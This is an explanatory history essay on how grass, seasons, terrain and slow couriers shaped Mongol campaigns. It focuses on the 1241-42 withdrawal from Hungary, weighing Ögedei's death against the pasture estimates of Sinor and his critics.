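# Where pasture, climate and terrain slowed or stopped the Mongol armies

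## What Mongol speed depended on

The Mongols were nomadic herders from the grasslands north of China. In 1206 their leaders acclaimed one chief, Temüjin, as Chinggis Khan (Genghis Khan in the older spelling). Over the next seventy years or so he and his descendants conquered northern China, Central Asia, Iran, Iraq, the Russian principalities and at last southern China, and built the largest land empire in history. They did it mainly with cavalry. In open country few opponents could catch a Mongol army or get away from one, yet in five theatres the conquest slowed, stopped or went into reverse:

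- Hungary, 1241–42: the Mongols destroyed the royal army, occupied much of the country for a year, and left.
- Syria, 1260, 1281 and 1299–1300: two occupations, neither of which lasted, and a defeat between them.
- Southern Song China, 1235–79: a conquest, but one that took more than four decades.
- Japan, 1274 and 1281: two invasions by sea, both failures.
- Đại Việt, a kingdom in what is now northern Vietnam, 1257–58, 1285 and 1287–88: three invasions and three withdrawals.

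Some or all of these outcomes may have resulted from politics and enemy resistance, or from grass, mud, heat, rivers and the sea. To judge between these explanations, readers need to know who ruled the Mongols at each date and what kept their armies moving.

### The khans and the successor states

A single Great Khan ruled the empire, and an assembly of Mongol princes, the quriltai, chose him. Chinggis died in 1227. His son Ögedei reigned from 1229 to 1241, Ögedei's son Güyük from 1246 to 1248, and Möngke, another grandson of Chinggis, from 1251 to 1259. There were gaps between reigns because the princes could take years to agree on a successor. Möngke sent one brother, Hülegü, to the Middle East and another, Qubilai, against Song China. When Möngke died in 1259, Qubilai and a third brother, Ariq Böke, both claimed the throne. Qubilai won and reigned until 1294, but few Mongols outside China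 and Mongolia followed his orders.

By then the empire had split into rival states that fought one another. Batu, a grandson of Chinggis, had founded the Golden Horde on the lower Volga after leaving Hungary. Hülegü had founded the Ilkhanate in Iran and Iraq, the descendants of Chinggis's son Chaghadai held Central Asia, and Qubilai's family ruled China as the Yuan dynasty. The khans of the Golden Horde regarded Azerbaijan, the best pasture in the Ilkhanate, as their own inheritance, and they attacked in 1262–63 (Smith 2005, *Nomads on Ponies vs. Slaves on Horses*). On any campaign after 1259, a Mongol commander therefore had to consider rival Mongol states as well as the enemy in front of him.

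### Ponies, grass and food

Mongol soldiers rode ponies that were small for the weight they carried, so each man brought spare horses, called remounts, and rode them in turn. The historian John Masson Smith, in *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, puts a pony's average weight at 600 pounds (about 270 kilograms) and its comfortable load at about 100 pounds, well below the weight of a grown man. Smith counts five ponies to a man. The Cambridge Blog (2009) gives at least three remounts. According to a *Military History Quarterly* article on HistoryNet, records range from two horses per soldier to eighteen, and most historians settle on five or six. A count of five fits the report of John of Plano Carpini, a papal envoy to the Mongols in the 1240s, that a horse ridden one day was then rested for three or four.

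The Mongols could keep these strings of ponies because animals that small can live on steppe grazing alone. The bigger horses of farming states need fodder, which somebody has to haul, but a Mongol army could leave the fodder wagons behind. Its ponies would eat bark, leaves and roots if they had to, and Smith adds that in winter they ate snow when the water froze.

The same arrangement tied the army to pasture. Five ponies eat far more than one, and a pony that feeds itself needs hours to do it. Smith (2007), in *Hülegü Moves West*, allows about four hours of walking in a day's march and eight of grazing. Chinggis ordered his men to take the bridles off on the march so that nobody could gallop. Every animal needed grass every evening, and no single valley could feed the ponies of tens of thousands of men for long. So the Mongols spread out and kept moving, which also let separate columns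 converge on an enemy from several sides. They also saved grass in advance. Roger of Torre Maggiore, an Italian cleric caught in Hungary by the invasion, wrote that the year before it the Mongols withdrew four or five days' distance from the frontier and left the borderland untouched so that they would find food and fodder there when they returned.

The animals also fed the men, though historians differ over how. Smith emphasizes meat: one pony yields about 240 pounds, enough to feed 200 men for a day, so a force in which every man brought one extra pony could eat for about seven months. The HistoryNet article gives more weight to fermented mare's milk and estimates that five horses and a sheep or two could sustain a soldier for up to two-thirds of a year. Smith says the soldiers rode geldings, which give no milk, while the article says most of each soldier's horses were mares. Mares give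 most of their milk between June and October, so in winter the men must have relied on meat whichever account is right.

Smith finds that Mongol armies usually left their families, sheep and cattle behind in guarded base camps, so popular descriptions of armies driving great flocks along with them need qualifying. Bringing the flocks would have required far more pasture. A household needed about 100 sheep, and five sheep graze as much as one horse, so a soldier with five horses who brought his flock would have needed enough grass for twenty-five. Bringing only one or two sheep per man would have added less than a tenth to the grazing, and there is good evidence that some armies did this.

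### The campaigning year

Mongol commanders preferred to fight in autumn and winter, when most armies of the time went home. On the dry steppe, the snow is usually thin enough for a pony to dig through to the grass, and in Russia the cold froze rivers that would have blocked the way. In the Middle East, winter brought milder temperatures, which were safer for horses, and its rain provided pasture and drinking water. The ponies also started the season fat. Hülegü spent the summer of 1255 in the mountains around Almalyk, in Central Asia, largely so that his ponies could feed.

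But this meant the Mongols could not easily ignore the seasons. By spring the horses were thin and needed new grass, and in hot countries they also needed to move to cooler land. Smith traces the same pattern in Syria and northern India, where Mongol forces arrived in the cold months and returned to cool highlands in late winter or early spring, whether or not they had finished. An army fed from granaries can stay outside a besieged city through a bad season, but an army that depends on grazing animals has to go where there is grass.

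### A day's ride and a whole campaign

Accounts of Mongol speed often confuse the distance an army could cover in a day with its operational speed, which is how fast it completed a whole campaign, including marching, feeding, besieging and holding ground. Operational speed decided wars. World History Encyclopedia's *Mongol Warfare* gives the often-repeated figure of 95 to 120 kilometres for a single day, but no army kept that up. Messengers travelled even faster because they had fresh horses waiting at relay stations. The other figures in this table come from Smith's studies, converted from miles.

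| Movement | Kilometres per day |
|---|---|
| Mongol riders, best single day | 95–120 |
| Mongol army, Mongolia to the Volga, 1236 | about 27 |
| Ilkhanid army entering Syria, 1299 | about 24 |
| Alexander the Great's army, average | about 21 |
| Ox-drawn wagons | about 16 |
| Hülegü's army, Mongolia to Baghdad, days on the move | 8–10 |
| Hülegü's army, same march, halts included | about 6.5 |
| Nomads migrating with all their herds | 3–5 |

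The figure for 1236 is uncertain because Smith has to assume that the army set out in spring. Even so, the speeds in the table are modest. A Mongol army on the march covered one and a half times as much ground as an ox-train, and not much more than Alexander's men had covered on foot and horseback fifteen centuries earlier. Much of the Mongols' advantage must have come instead from having no train to wait for and from moving in several columns at once.

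Hülegü's march shows how far operational speed could fall below that. He left Mongolia in the autumn of 1254 to destroy the Assassins, an Ismaili sect with mountain castles across northern Iran, and then the caliphate at Baghdad. He reached Baghdad on 22 January 1258, having covered nearly 8,000 kilometres in some 1,200 days. Smith gives several reasons for the slow pace. Hülegü expected sieges and brought a thousand Chinese artillerymen, perhaps with their families, whose gear had to travel by wagon. He may have taken fewer ponies per man than usual, which would have meant shorter marches, though Smith calls this speculation. He also stopped to collect troops and supplies from local rulers, and to hold banquets, one of which, at Samarqand, lasted nearly forty days.

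The other delays came from the need for pasture and from the weather. Hülegü's army stayed about three months in the summer pastures at Almalyk. Blizzards in northern Afghanistan then forced it into an unplanned winter camp. In north-eastern Iran it halted for a month to graze, until the land was bare. From late April to late September 1257 Hülegü moved about between Dinavar, Hamadan and Tabriz, apparently because he had learned how harmful the Iraqi summer was to ponies. Excluding the blizzard halt, for which no exact dates survive, these stops took about nine of the campaign's thirty-nine months. That is a sizeable share for a successful campaign, especially as Möngke's envoys had reserved the pastures along the route as far as the Oxus, the river on the edge of Afghanistan.

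### Delay, halt, retreat

A physical limit can delay a campaign, halt it or force a retreat. A delayed army loses weeks or months and then carries on, as Hülegü's did after the blizzard. A halted army stays in the field but gets no further, as when cavalry without boats reach an unfrozen river. An army has to retreat, even after a victory, when its men and horses cannot live where they are. These outcomes are easy to confuse in hindsight. A delay that lasts until the khan dies, or until the enemy has raised a new army, will look in the chronicles like a retreat for political reasons.

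The most direct evidence that pasture, climate or terrain slowed or stopped an army is testimony from the time, especially where the writer gives the reason himself. For the month of grazing in Iran, a Persian chronicle records that the army moved on once "mountain and plain had been denuded of grass". The case for the summer of 1257 is weaker, because Smith has only the dates and the known heat of Iraq. Testimony may also record a real shortage that did not decide the outcome. In November 1256, outside the Assassin castle of Maymun Diz, some of Hülegü's generals complained that the horses were lean and that fodder would have to come from as far away as Armenia and Kirman. Hülegü attacked anyway, and the castle surrendered twelve days after he had arrived.

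Tree rings are the main physical record of the thirteenth-century climate, and they are useful because they are independent of writers who might have wanted to excuse a defeat or flatter a khan. Trees that are short of water grow thin rings in dry years. Researchers match recent rings against weather-station records, then use older rings to estimate moisture or temperature year by year. These estimates are rough, mostly cover summer, and describe a region rather than a particular valley. *The Climate and Environment of the Mongol Conquest* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge history of the empire, describes climate reconstructions in general as highly uncertain.

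A shortage or bad weather can explain a decision only if it came first, and the case is stronger if the army moved again once conditions eased. Timing alone is weak evidence, because other things happen in the same month. Most of the Mongol army left Syria in the spring of 1260, as the dry season approached and a struggle for the throne began in the east. Historians long attributed the withdrawal to the succession. Smith (1984), in *Ayn Jalut*, thought that explanation inaccurate or inadequate, but the dates alone cannot settle the disagreement.

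### A wetter Mongolia

The environment could also help the Mongols, and the best-known claim that it did concerns their first conquests. Pederson, Hessl and colleagues (2014), in *Pluvials, droughts, the Mongol Empire, and modern Mongolia*, built a 1,112-year record of summer moisture from 107 Siberian pines, living and dead, on a lava flow in central Mongolia. The record accounts for 56 per cent of the variation in modern measurements. It shows severe drought in the 1180s, when the Mongol tribes were at war with one another. Every year from 1211 to 1225 was wetter than the long-term average, a run unmatched in the record, and drought returned in 1226. Pederson and colleagues propose that the rain grew more grass, which fed more horses and let Chinggis and Ögedei gather armies and courts in one place, around the new capital in the Orkhon valley.

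The tree rings rise and fall with satellite measurements of plant growth on the same steppe, so the link between rain and grass is well supported. That more grass helped the Mongols conquer is an inference, and the dates limit it. Chinggis had united Mongolia by 1206, and by 1211, the first of the fifteen wet years, he already had an army of some 105,000 men by Smith's count. The rain came too late to create that army, though it may well have kept it supplied with horses. Hessl herself told Scientific American, in *Rise of Genghis Khan Linked to Unusual Rains in Mongolia*, that climate "certainly wasn't the only thing shaping events".

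Not every record shows a wet spell. *Central Mongolian lake sediments reveal new insights on climate change* (Struck, Bliedtner and colleagues, 2022) reports generally dry conditions from about 700 to 1300, based on a core from the bed of Lake Telmen. But the two methods used to date the core differ by up to 246 years in places, so fifteen wet summers could easily fail to show up in it.

Further west, drought may have helped the Mongols. In *Drought facilitated the westward expansion of the Mongol Empire in the 1230s*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used tree rings from European Russia to show that 1230–38 was among the driest spells there in more than a thousand years. It ended just as Batu's armies were overrunning the Russian principalities. They suggest that drought weakened the farming states and left the plains hard and fast for cavalry. But they acknowledge that less rain also means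 less grass, and their reconstruction cannot show which effect mattered more to the Mongols. Wet years in Mongolia could also have helped, by feeding the pastures where the Mongols bred their horses. But an explanation that counts both wet and dry weather as a help could fit almost any victory, and it is hard to test without contemporary records of what the horses ate.

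## Did the death of Ögedei end the Hungarian campaign?

The best-known explanation for the Mongol departure from Hungary, and the usual one in textbooks, is that Batu heard the Great Khan Ögedei was dead and turned back because the princes had to choose a successor. Ögedei died in Mongolia on 11 December 1241, and less than four months later Batu's army was marching out of Europe. If his death was the reason, the withdrawal is little evidence of physical limits, since the army would have left whatever the state of the pasture. The case for this explanation depends largely on dates, and in particular on how fast a message could cross Asia in winter.

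### The campaign of 1241–42

Ögedei and the princes planned the western campaign at a quriltai in 1235. All four branches of Chinggis's family sent princes, with Batu in command and the veteran general Sübe'etei to advise him. They took Kiev on 6 December 1240, and by the end of that year they had overrun the Volga region, most of the Russian principalities and the steppe north of the Black Sea.

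They then moved on Hungary from several directions. One column went through Poland, defeated Duke Henry II of Silesia at Liegnitz (now Legnica) on 9 April 1241, and turned south through Moravia. Batu's own column broke through the Verecke Pass, in the north-eastern Carpathians, on 12 March. Other columns entered Transylvania, where they took the mining town of Rodna on 31 March and Brașov on 4 April. On 11 April Batu met the royal army of King Béla IV at Mohi, on the river Sajó. His men crossed the river in the dark, surrounded the Hungarian camp by dawn and destroyed most of the army as it fled. Another Mongol force was taking Sibiu, in southern Transylvania, on the same day. Pow (2020) infers from the shared date, in *Conquest and Withdrawal*, a doctoral dissertation on the invasion, that Batu won at Mohi without some of his columns.

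Mongol advance units reached Pest four days after the battle, according to *Changing Objectives of Batu's Campaign in Hungary* (Yurasov, 2026). The army occupied the country east of the Danube, including the Great Hungarian Plain, a lowland grassland of about 100,000 square kilometres. It stayed on that side of the river until the Danube froze. Most historians date the crossing to January or February 1242, though one medieval source dates it to Christmas Day. The Mongols plundered Óbuda and the town of Esztergom. Qadan, a son of Ögedei, chased Béla to the Adriatic, where the king escaped to an island near Trogir.

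Pow concludes that the main Mongol army went home through the Carpathians and that only Qadan's force took the route through Serbia, though maps tend to show the entire army going south-east along the Danube. Roger of Torre Maggiore, who was marching with the army as a prisoner, remembered it moving slowly east, back into Transylvania, with great carts of plunder and with men searching for anything they had missed on the way in. He escaped into a wood and for two days could hear the army going by. Thomas of Split, a chronicler on the Dalmatian coast, wrote that Qadan's force left at the end of March. It crossed Serbia and joined Batu in Bulgaria. Sinor (1999), in *The Mongols in the West*, writes that the whole evacuation was finished by May.

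The army does not seem to have hurried afterwards. It spent the winter of 1242–43 in the northern Caucasus, still fighting, and reached the Volga only around the end of 1243.

### Rogers's four kinds of explanation

Thirteenth-century writers had little to offer on why the Mongols went. Many of them saw the hand of God, and others credited the German crusaders who were supposed to be coming. Modern historians have produced so many answers that Greg S. Rogers, in *An Examination of Historians' Explanations for the Mongol Withdrawal from Central Europe* (1996), sorted them into four families:

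- Political: the death of Ögedei called Batu away.
- Geographical: the Hungarian grassland could not feed the Mongols' horses, as Denis Sinor first argued in 1972.
- Military weakness: losses and resistance had left the army unable to go on, or unwilling to.
- Gradual conquest: Batu never meant to stay in 1242, and the invasion was a raid or a first blow before a later conquest.

Later proposals, including one that attributes the withdrawal to the cold, wet spring of 1242, more or less fit into these families. The families are hard to combine because they assume different Mongol aims. If the army came only to raid, for example, its withdrawal needs no special explanation.

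The gradual-conquest explanation was most popular in the 1950s, when the Hungarian historians Emma Lederer and Ödön Schütz treated the invasion as a large reconnaissance, like those the Mongols had sent ahead of other conquests. But Batu came in person, with his whole army and his best commanders, and the Mongols began to govern. Roger described about a hundred officials who kept order and dispensed justice in the occupied districts. They met almost every week, and the one he served had charge of nearly a thousand villages. These officials later summoned villagers to bring gifts and then killed them. The columns may even have been marking out future shares for the princes, since Qadan and his partner took the silver-mining district while another prince took the salt mines and the main trade routes.

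Yurasov thinks Batu meant to annex Hungary in 1241, but by early 1242 wanted only to plunder it and to capture the king and force him to pay tribute. This is a reasonable reading of the troop movements, although Yurasov has to infer Batu's intentions from them. The evidence of the officials is harder to dismiss. Batu seems to have intended to keep at least the eastern half of the country and then to have changed his mind, and an advantage of the political explanation is that it gives a sudden reason for the change.

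### The case for the khan's death

The main evidence that Ögedei's death ended the campaign comes from John of Plano Carpini, the papal envoy who reached Mongolia in 1246 in time to see Ögedei's son Güyük enthroned. Carpini was gathering intelligence for a Europe that expected another invasion, so he had good reason to find out why the last one had stopped. He reported that a woman of the royal household had poisoned Ögedei while the army was in Hungary, and that the army retreated because of this. In another passage he wrote that the Mongols had planned to fight for thirty years, but that after the poisoning "they have rested from battle until the present time". C. de Bridia, a Franciscan who drew on the same embassy, stated more explicitly that Batu heard of the death while in Hungary and immediately went back to the steppe.

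Roger's account can also support this explanation. He wrote that the Mongols besieging the monastery of Pannonhalma, west of the Danube, were "suddenly called back". He did not say who had called them or why, but his account would be consistent with the arrival of a courier from the east. Even Pow (2012), in an earlier thesis that rejects the political explanation, concedes that it would be a striking coincidence if the Mongols had broken off a successful campaign three months after the khan's death without knowing that he was dead.

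A khan's death was also dangerous in a way that a European king's usually was not, because the Mongols had no fixed rule of succession. Any male relative with enough support might take the throne, and Joseph Fletcher argued in 1986 that every change of ruler therefore endangered the state itself. He pointed out that the Mongols also broke off a campaign in India in 1241, after capturing Lahore.

Stephen G. Haw, in *The deaths of two Khaghans* (2013), argues that Batu withdrew because Ögedei had died, and explains why he nevertheless never went to Mongolia to help choose a successor. According to Haw, Batu wanted to obstruct Güyük's succession and could do so better from his own territory than from an assembly in Mongolia. From the Volga he could influence the other princes, and by refusing to attend he could delay a decision.

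Haw's argument depends on Batu and Güyük having been enemies, and there is good evidence that they were. The *Secret History of the Mongols*, a chronicle from the Mongol side, describes a feast during the western campaign at which Batu drank first, as the senior prince present. Güyük and another prince took offence and walked out, and one of the insults that followed compared Batu to a bearded woman. Batu complained to Ögedei, Güyük's father, who sided with Batu. Güyük left the campaign in the autumn of 1240 on Ögedei's orders. When the quriltai to choose a new khan was finally called for 1243, Batu pleaded illness and refused to go, although Sübe'etei urged him to attend. By the time Güyük died in 1248, the two men were close to civil war.

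Haw also compares the 1242 withdrawal with what happened after Möngke's death in 1259, when the Mongols halted their campaigns in Song China and Syria. Ögedei's death could presumably have stopped the Hungarian campaign in the same way.

### What counts against it

Carpini and C. de Bridia both relied on what a single embassy had heard, four years after the event, from Mongols and their Russian subjects, so their accounts are not independent. Carpini warned that the Mongols lied freely to foreigners. An informant who did not want to admit to trouble in Hungary could have used the khan's death as an excuse.

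The poisoning was only a rumour. Rashid al-Din, a minister of the Ilkhanate who wrote a history of the Mongols around 1300, recorded that some people accused the woman who had served Ögedei his drink, a sister-in-law of his younger brother Tolui. A senior nobleman ended the talk by pointing out that Ögedei was always drinking to excess. Carpini could still have been right about the effect of the death, but his mistake about its cause shows that he was picking up court rumours.

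Pow suggests how Ögedei's death might have come to be seen as the cause of the withdrawal. In a thirteenth-century Russian chronicle, Güyük leaves the siege of Kiev because he has heard that the Great Khan is dead. That cannot be right, since Kiev fell a year before Ögedei died. People had apparently confused Güyük's recall in 1240 with his accession in 1246, and they may have added Batu's withdrawal to the same story. This is a guess, but a sensible one, because Carpini relied heavily on Russian interpreters and informants.

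Rashid al-Din contradicts the friars. He states plainly that news of the khan's death had not yet reached Batu's army when it turned back from Hungary in 1242. He was writing some sixty years later, but Pow traces this part of his history to an original Mongolian report. Rashid al-Din's patrons descended from Tolui, and he tended to give their branch of the family undue prominence, but it is hard to see what they would have gained from a false statement about when Batu got the news.

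Later writers gave other reasons for the withdrawal. In a Persian history from the fifteenth or early sixteenth century, Ögedei himself orders the army home, and in another, from the 1520s, Batu makes the decision. Both retell the account of the historian Juvaini, who lived at the time of the invasion and whose version stops at the Mongol victory. The later writers seem to have added the explanations because they noticed that Juvaini gave none.

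Carpini's claim that the Mongols rested from battle is wrong. They attacked Song China in 1242 and again in 1245. In 1243 the general Baiju defeated the Seljuk Turks of Anatolia, one of the larger Mongol victories of the decade, and the kingdom of Lesser Armenia submitted soon afterwards. Another army entered Syria in 1244 and demanded submission from its Muslim rulers and from the crusader prince of Antioch. Evidently no custom obliged Mongol armies to stop fighting until they had a new khan. This evidence counts less against Haw's version than against the textbook one, because Baiju was a general, not a prince with a claim to protect, and Batu may have had private reasons to withdraw that did not apply to Baiju.

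Batu's behaviour after leaving Hungary fits neither version well. If he had wanted to attend the quriltai, he would have sent at least part of his army ahead, and if he had wanted to hold the Volga against Güyük, he would presumably have gone straight there. Instead he took more than a year and a half over the journey and fought a winter campaign on the way. Sinor once accepted Carpini's explanation but came to regard it as a mistake that historians had copied from one another. He went too far when he described Batu as loyal to Güyük, but he was right that nothing in Batu's movements suggests an urgent summons.

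The deaths of later khans help explain why the Mongols did not return to complete the conquest. According to Wilson's (2026) review, *Conquest and Withdrawal*, the book that grew out of Pow's dissertation of the same title, argues that the Mongols expected to return with a larger army but were prevented by the deaths of Güyük and Möngke and the break-up of the empire. The Golden Horde continued to threaten and raid its western neighbours for decades, but without the resources of a united empire. Standard accounts tend to merge the question of why the Mongols did not return with the separate question of why Batu left.

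### Could the news have reached Hungary in time?

For the political explanation to work, somebody in Mongolia had to decide to tell Batu, one or more riders had to cross the winter steppe, and Batu had to make up his mind and send out his orders, all within the 110 days from 11 December 1241 to 31 March 1242. Pow's most original contribution is collecting the journey times that medieval travellers recorded along the same route. The longest series comes from Carpini and William of Rubruck, another Franciscan, who visited Möngke's court in 1253–54.

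| Journey | Season | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Carpini, Kiev to Mongolia, 1246 | Late winter to July | About 142 days of travel |
| Carpini, Mongolia to the Volga, 1246–47 | Winter and spring | 173 days |
| Rubruck, Volga to Karakorum, 1253–54 | Autumn and winter | 112 days of travel |
| Rubruck, Möngke's court to Batu's, 1254 | Summer | About 70 days |
| King Het'um of Lesser Armenia, Volga to Möngke's court, 1254 | Summer | About 4 months |
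| Chang De, Karakorum to the Syr Darya, 1259 | Late winter | 44 days |
| Al-Umari's informants, Syr Darya to the Danube, fourteenth century | Not given | 4 months |

None of these journeys covers the whole distance, so Pow combines them. Rubruck reckoned that the stretch from the Don to the Danube took two months at the Mongols' pace. Together with his actual journey, that makes about 174 days from Hungary to Karakorum, Ögedei's capital. Chang De, an envoy whom Möngke sent to Hülegü, took 44 days to reach the Syr Darya, the river that runs past Tashkent to the Aral Sea. Adding the Syrian writer al-Umari's four months for the rest gives a total of about 164 days. Both totals are well over 110 days, and they are close for estimates based on such different sources.

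But these travellers were envoys and merchants, who had to eat, sleep and arrive unharmed, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. A message could pass from one rider to the next, and the Mongols' relay stations, the yam, existed for this purpose. Marco Polo claimed that express couriers in Qubilai's China rode 250 miles (400 kilometres) in a day. At that rate the news would have reached Hungary before the end of December.

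The political explanation requires a far slower pace than Polo's figure, which can't safely be applied to the steppe of 1242. Yurasov gives the straight-line distance from Karakorum to the middle Danube as nearly 6,000 kilometres, or about 55 kilometres a day over 110 days. The real road was longer because it went round lakes and through mountain passes, but adding a third to the distance raises the daily figure only to about 73 kilometres. Charles XII of Sweden averaged more than 100 kilometres a day for sixteen days when he rode home across Europe in 1714, without handing over to other riders.

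Some of Pow's own examples come close to the required speed. Rubruck returned from Möngke's court to Batu's in summer, covering a straight-line distance of roughly 4,000 kilometres in 70 days, or about 57 kilometres a day. Chang De covered about 2,700 kilometres in 44 days in February and March, or about 61 kilometres a day. A courier who kept up Chang De's pace all the way to the Danube would have arrived at about the time the army left. Distance alone therefore does not rule out the messenger, and the objection has to rest on the season, the state of the road and the time lost at either end.

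Rubruck got home quickly because he took a short cut north of Lake Balkhash. Riders could use that route only in summer, because it had no towns and grass grew only along the riverbanks. Even in summer, his party ran out of food and nearly exhausted its horses. A courier in December had to go further south, through cold that Rubruck's guide said could split rocks and trees. Carpini, who travelled home in winter, often slept on the snow and took 173 days just to reach the Volga. Ponies that had to dig for grass under the snow lost hours of travel. Stations with stored fodder would have prevented this delay where they existed.

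In Mongolia and northern China, relay stations stood about a day's ride apart, and Ögedei had supplied and guarded them. Further west they were much rarer. In the *Secret History*, Ögedei complains that messengers are slow and a burden on the people, and his brother Chaghadai proposes to join his own line of stations to Ögedei's and to ask Batu to do the same. The link to Batu's lands was therefore quite new when Ögedei died, if it existed at all. Eleven years later, between the Volga and the Syr Darya, Rubruck sometimes rode for three days without finding a station. Chang De's fast journey proves little about this stretch, because his road lay entirely east of it and he travelled seventeen years after Ögedei's death. Batu was probably not cut off, since armies on the march left small detachments behind to serve as stations, according to C. de Bridia. But messengers would still have been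 slowed on this stretch, which was more than a thousand kilometres long.

Ögedei's widows quarrelled over who should govern. Töregene, who won, was Güyük's mother, and she had little reason to hurry the news to Batu, her son's chief enemy, while he commanded the largest army in the west. Juvaini wrote that she sent messengers to the princes, but he didn't say when. Batu is also unlikely to have left Hungary as soon as the news arrived, because he had to consult other princes and get orders to Qadan on the Adriatic.

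Small delays considerably raise the speed the courier needed. If the court and Batu's council used up thirty days between them, the courier had 80 left and needed to average 75 kilometres a day in a straight line. The date the withdrawal began matters just as much. Thomas of Split's end of March is when Qadan left Dalmatia to join an army that was already withdrawing, so Batu must have decided earlier. Yurasov has most of the army leaving by early March. That leaves about 84 days and a pace of 71 kilometres a day, or, with the same thirty days of delay, 54 days and a pace of about 110. A well-run relay could manage that pace, but the one Rubruck described hardly could.

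Yurasov believes that the news reached Batu and gave him a pretext for leaving, but that the real cause was an army that was wearing out and could not replace its losses. His own dating weakens this conclusion, because he puts the departure earlier than most, and the earlier the army left, the less likely it is that Batu had heard anything. Pow is more careful, granting that the travel times do not prove that no messenger got through and relying on them only in combination with Rashid al-Din's statement and the army's leisurely return. On that combined evidence, Batu probably ordered the withdrawal without knowing that Ögedei was dead, though one exceptionally fast messenger could have reached him in time.

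Politics could still have influenced Batu. Ögedei had been seriously ill in his last years, and Pow thinks that Batu and the other princes may have known it. Güyük and Möngke had gone home in 1240, presumably with their troops, and the princes who remained did not all get on. Batu might well have wanted to be nearer his own lands before the khan died. But an illness that had lasted for years does not explain why he left in March 1242 and not six months earlier or later. Something must have changed in Hungary itself to make him leave then.

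Slow communication was also a physical limit. It cannot have driven anybody out of Hungary, but it meant that the commander of the western army had to make his decision without knowing who ruled the empire. The Mongols later partly overcame this limit. By 1259 Chang De found guards and Chinese settlers along the road through Central Asia, and post stations with glass windows near the Syr Darya. But according to the official history of the Yuan dynasty, urgent riders on relay horses still needed more than 200 days to travel between Beijing and the lands of the Golden Horde.

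## Could the Hungarian plain feed the Mongol horses?

If Batu left Hungary without knowing that Ögedei was dead, he probably left because of something in Hungary, and a shortage of grass is the obvious candidate. The Great Hungarian Plain is the westernmost part of the Eurasian steppe, but mountains separate it from the rest. By March 1242, an army with several hundred thousand horses had been in the country for a year. Denis Sinor argued in 1972 that the plain was too small to support them. He held that view for the rest of his career, and it has had a lasting influence on English-language histories of the invasion.

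### One formula, two sets of figures

Sinor's argument depends on carrying capacity, the number of grazing animals an area can feed over a stated period without running out of grass. For a cavalry army, the calculation takes two divisions:

soldiers supported = pasture area ÷ area per horse per year ÷ horses per soldier

To compare mixed herds, historians count in animal units, each equal to one horse, one head of cattle, or five sheep or goats.

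Sinor's first estimate appeared in *Horse and Pasture in Inner Asian History*, which Pow quotes at length. It treats the entire plain, 100,000 square kilometres or 24,710,400 acres, as pasture. Sinor reckoned that one animal needs 10 acres of fairly productive range for a month's grazing, or 120 acres (about 49 hectares) for a year's. At that rate the plain could feed 205,920 horses, enough for 68,640 men with three horses each. He added that even this many could stay only if no other animals used the grass, an impossible condition.

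In 1999 Sinor redid the calculation with different figures. He counted only 42,000 square kilometres (10,378,425 acres) as grazing land and allowed 25 acres (about 10 hectares) per horse and five horses per man. On these figures, the plain could feed about 415,000 horses, enough for 83,027 men. He estimated the Mongol army at about 100,000 men after its losses, and concluded that it had run short of grass much as a modern armoured division runs short of fuel.

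The table compares the two versions with a recalculation of the second that uses a lower estimate of the pasture each horse needs. That estimate, 5 to 10 acres, comes from Stephen Haw, who defends the political explanation of the withdrawal.

| Version | Pasture (acres) | Acres per horse per year | Horses fed | Horses per soldier | Soldiers supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinor, 1972 | 24,710,400 | 120 | 205,920 | 3 | 68,640 |
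| Sinor, 1999 | 10,378,425 | 25 | about 415,000 | 5 | 83,027 |
| 1999 version with Haw's higher figure | 10,378,425 | 10 | about 1,038,000 | 5 | about 208,000 |
| 1999 version with Haw's lower figure | 10,378,425 | 5 | about 2,076,000 | 5 | about 415,000 |

Between 1972 and 1999, Sinor cut his estimate of the available pasture by 58 per cent and of the acreage each horse needed by 79 per cent, and he raised the number of horses per man by two-thirds. These changes nearly cancelled out, so his estimate of how many soldiers the plain could support rose by only 21 per cent. If he had corrected only the acreage per horse, his 1972 total would have been about 329,000 men, more than twice his highest estimate of the invading army.

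Pow suspects that Sinor had already settled on his conclusion and chose figures that kept the answer below the usual estimates of the Mongol army. There may be a more innocent explanation, since Sinor wrote in a footnote to the later article that he had taken account of remarks by Rudi Paul Lindner, who had published an article on the horses of the Huns in 1981. Whatever his reasons, the second result does not confirm the first, because every input had changed. If the 1999 figures were right, the 1972 figures had been badly wrong.

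The 1999 version also changes the number of horses per man partway through. Sinor began by saying that 100,000 men would need at least 400,000 horses, or four each. He calculated that the plain could feed about 415,000, which would have been just enough. The shortage appears only because he used five horses per man in the final step. Since estimates of the number of remounts vary so widely, a conclusion that depends on choosing five rather than four is weak.

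Sinor's first article also contained a second, higher estimate. Mongolia had about 3.9 million animal units in 1918, and Sinor treated the Hungarian range as one-twelfth the size of Mongolia's. This gave him a capacity of about 323,000, enough for nearly 108,000 men with three horses each. The estimate assumes that an acre of Hungary grows no more grass than an acre of Mongolia, although much of Mongolia is drier. Sinor nevertheless went on to use the lower figure.

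### What later herds show

Area per horse matters most because estimates range from 5 to 120 acres. No livestock count survives from 1241, but good ones exist from later centuries. *Climate of doubt* (Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues, 2017), a reply to a climatic explanation of the withdrawal, used several of these counts to argue against Sinor. Pow, a co-author, added more in his dissertation.

The best record comes from Debrecen, a town in the east of the plain. In 1770–72 its people kept 13,500 cattle, 1,100 horses and 18,000 sheep, or 18,200 animal units, on at most 200 square kilometres of grazing land. That is nearly a tenth of the number of animals that Sinor's 1972 estimate gave for the entire plain, on one five-hundredth of its area. The acreages in the next table are calculated from the herd sizes and areas that Pinke and colleagues and Pow report.

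| Place and date | Animal units | Land (square kilometres) | Acres per animal unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debrecen, 1770–72, grazing land only | 18,200 | 200 at most | 2.7 at most |
| Debrecen, same herd, all land inside the town's medieval boundary | 18,200 | 480 | 6.5 |
| Six Cuman settlements, 1861 | about 95,000, without pigs | about 1,100 | about 3 |
| Kecskemét, mid-seventeenth century | 30,000, cattle only | 3,000 | about 25 |

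Kecskemét comes out at exactly the acreage per animal that Sinor used in 1999. The real area must have been smaller, though nobody can say by how much. The figure counts only cattle, although towns like this one also kept horses and sheep, and the 3,000 square kilometres include everything within the boundary, while the pastures were some fifty separate tracts that the town rented. Debrecen is stronger evidence against Sinor. By the eighteenth century the town controlled about 1,437 square kilometres. Even if its animals had grazed all of that, including ploughland and woods, each would have had less than 20 acres.

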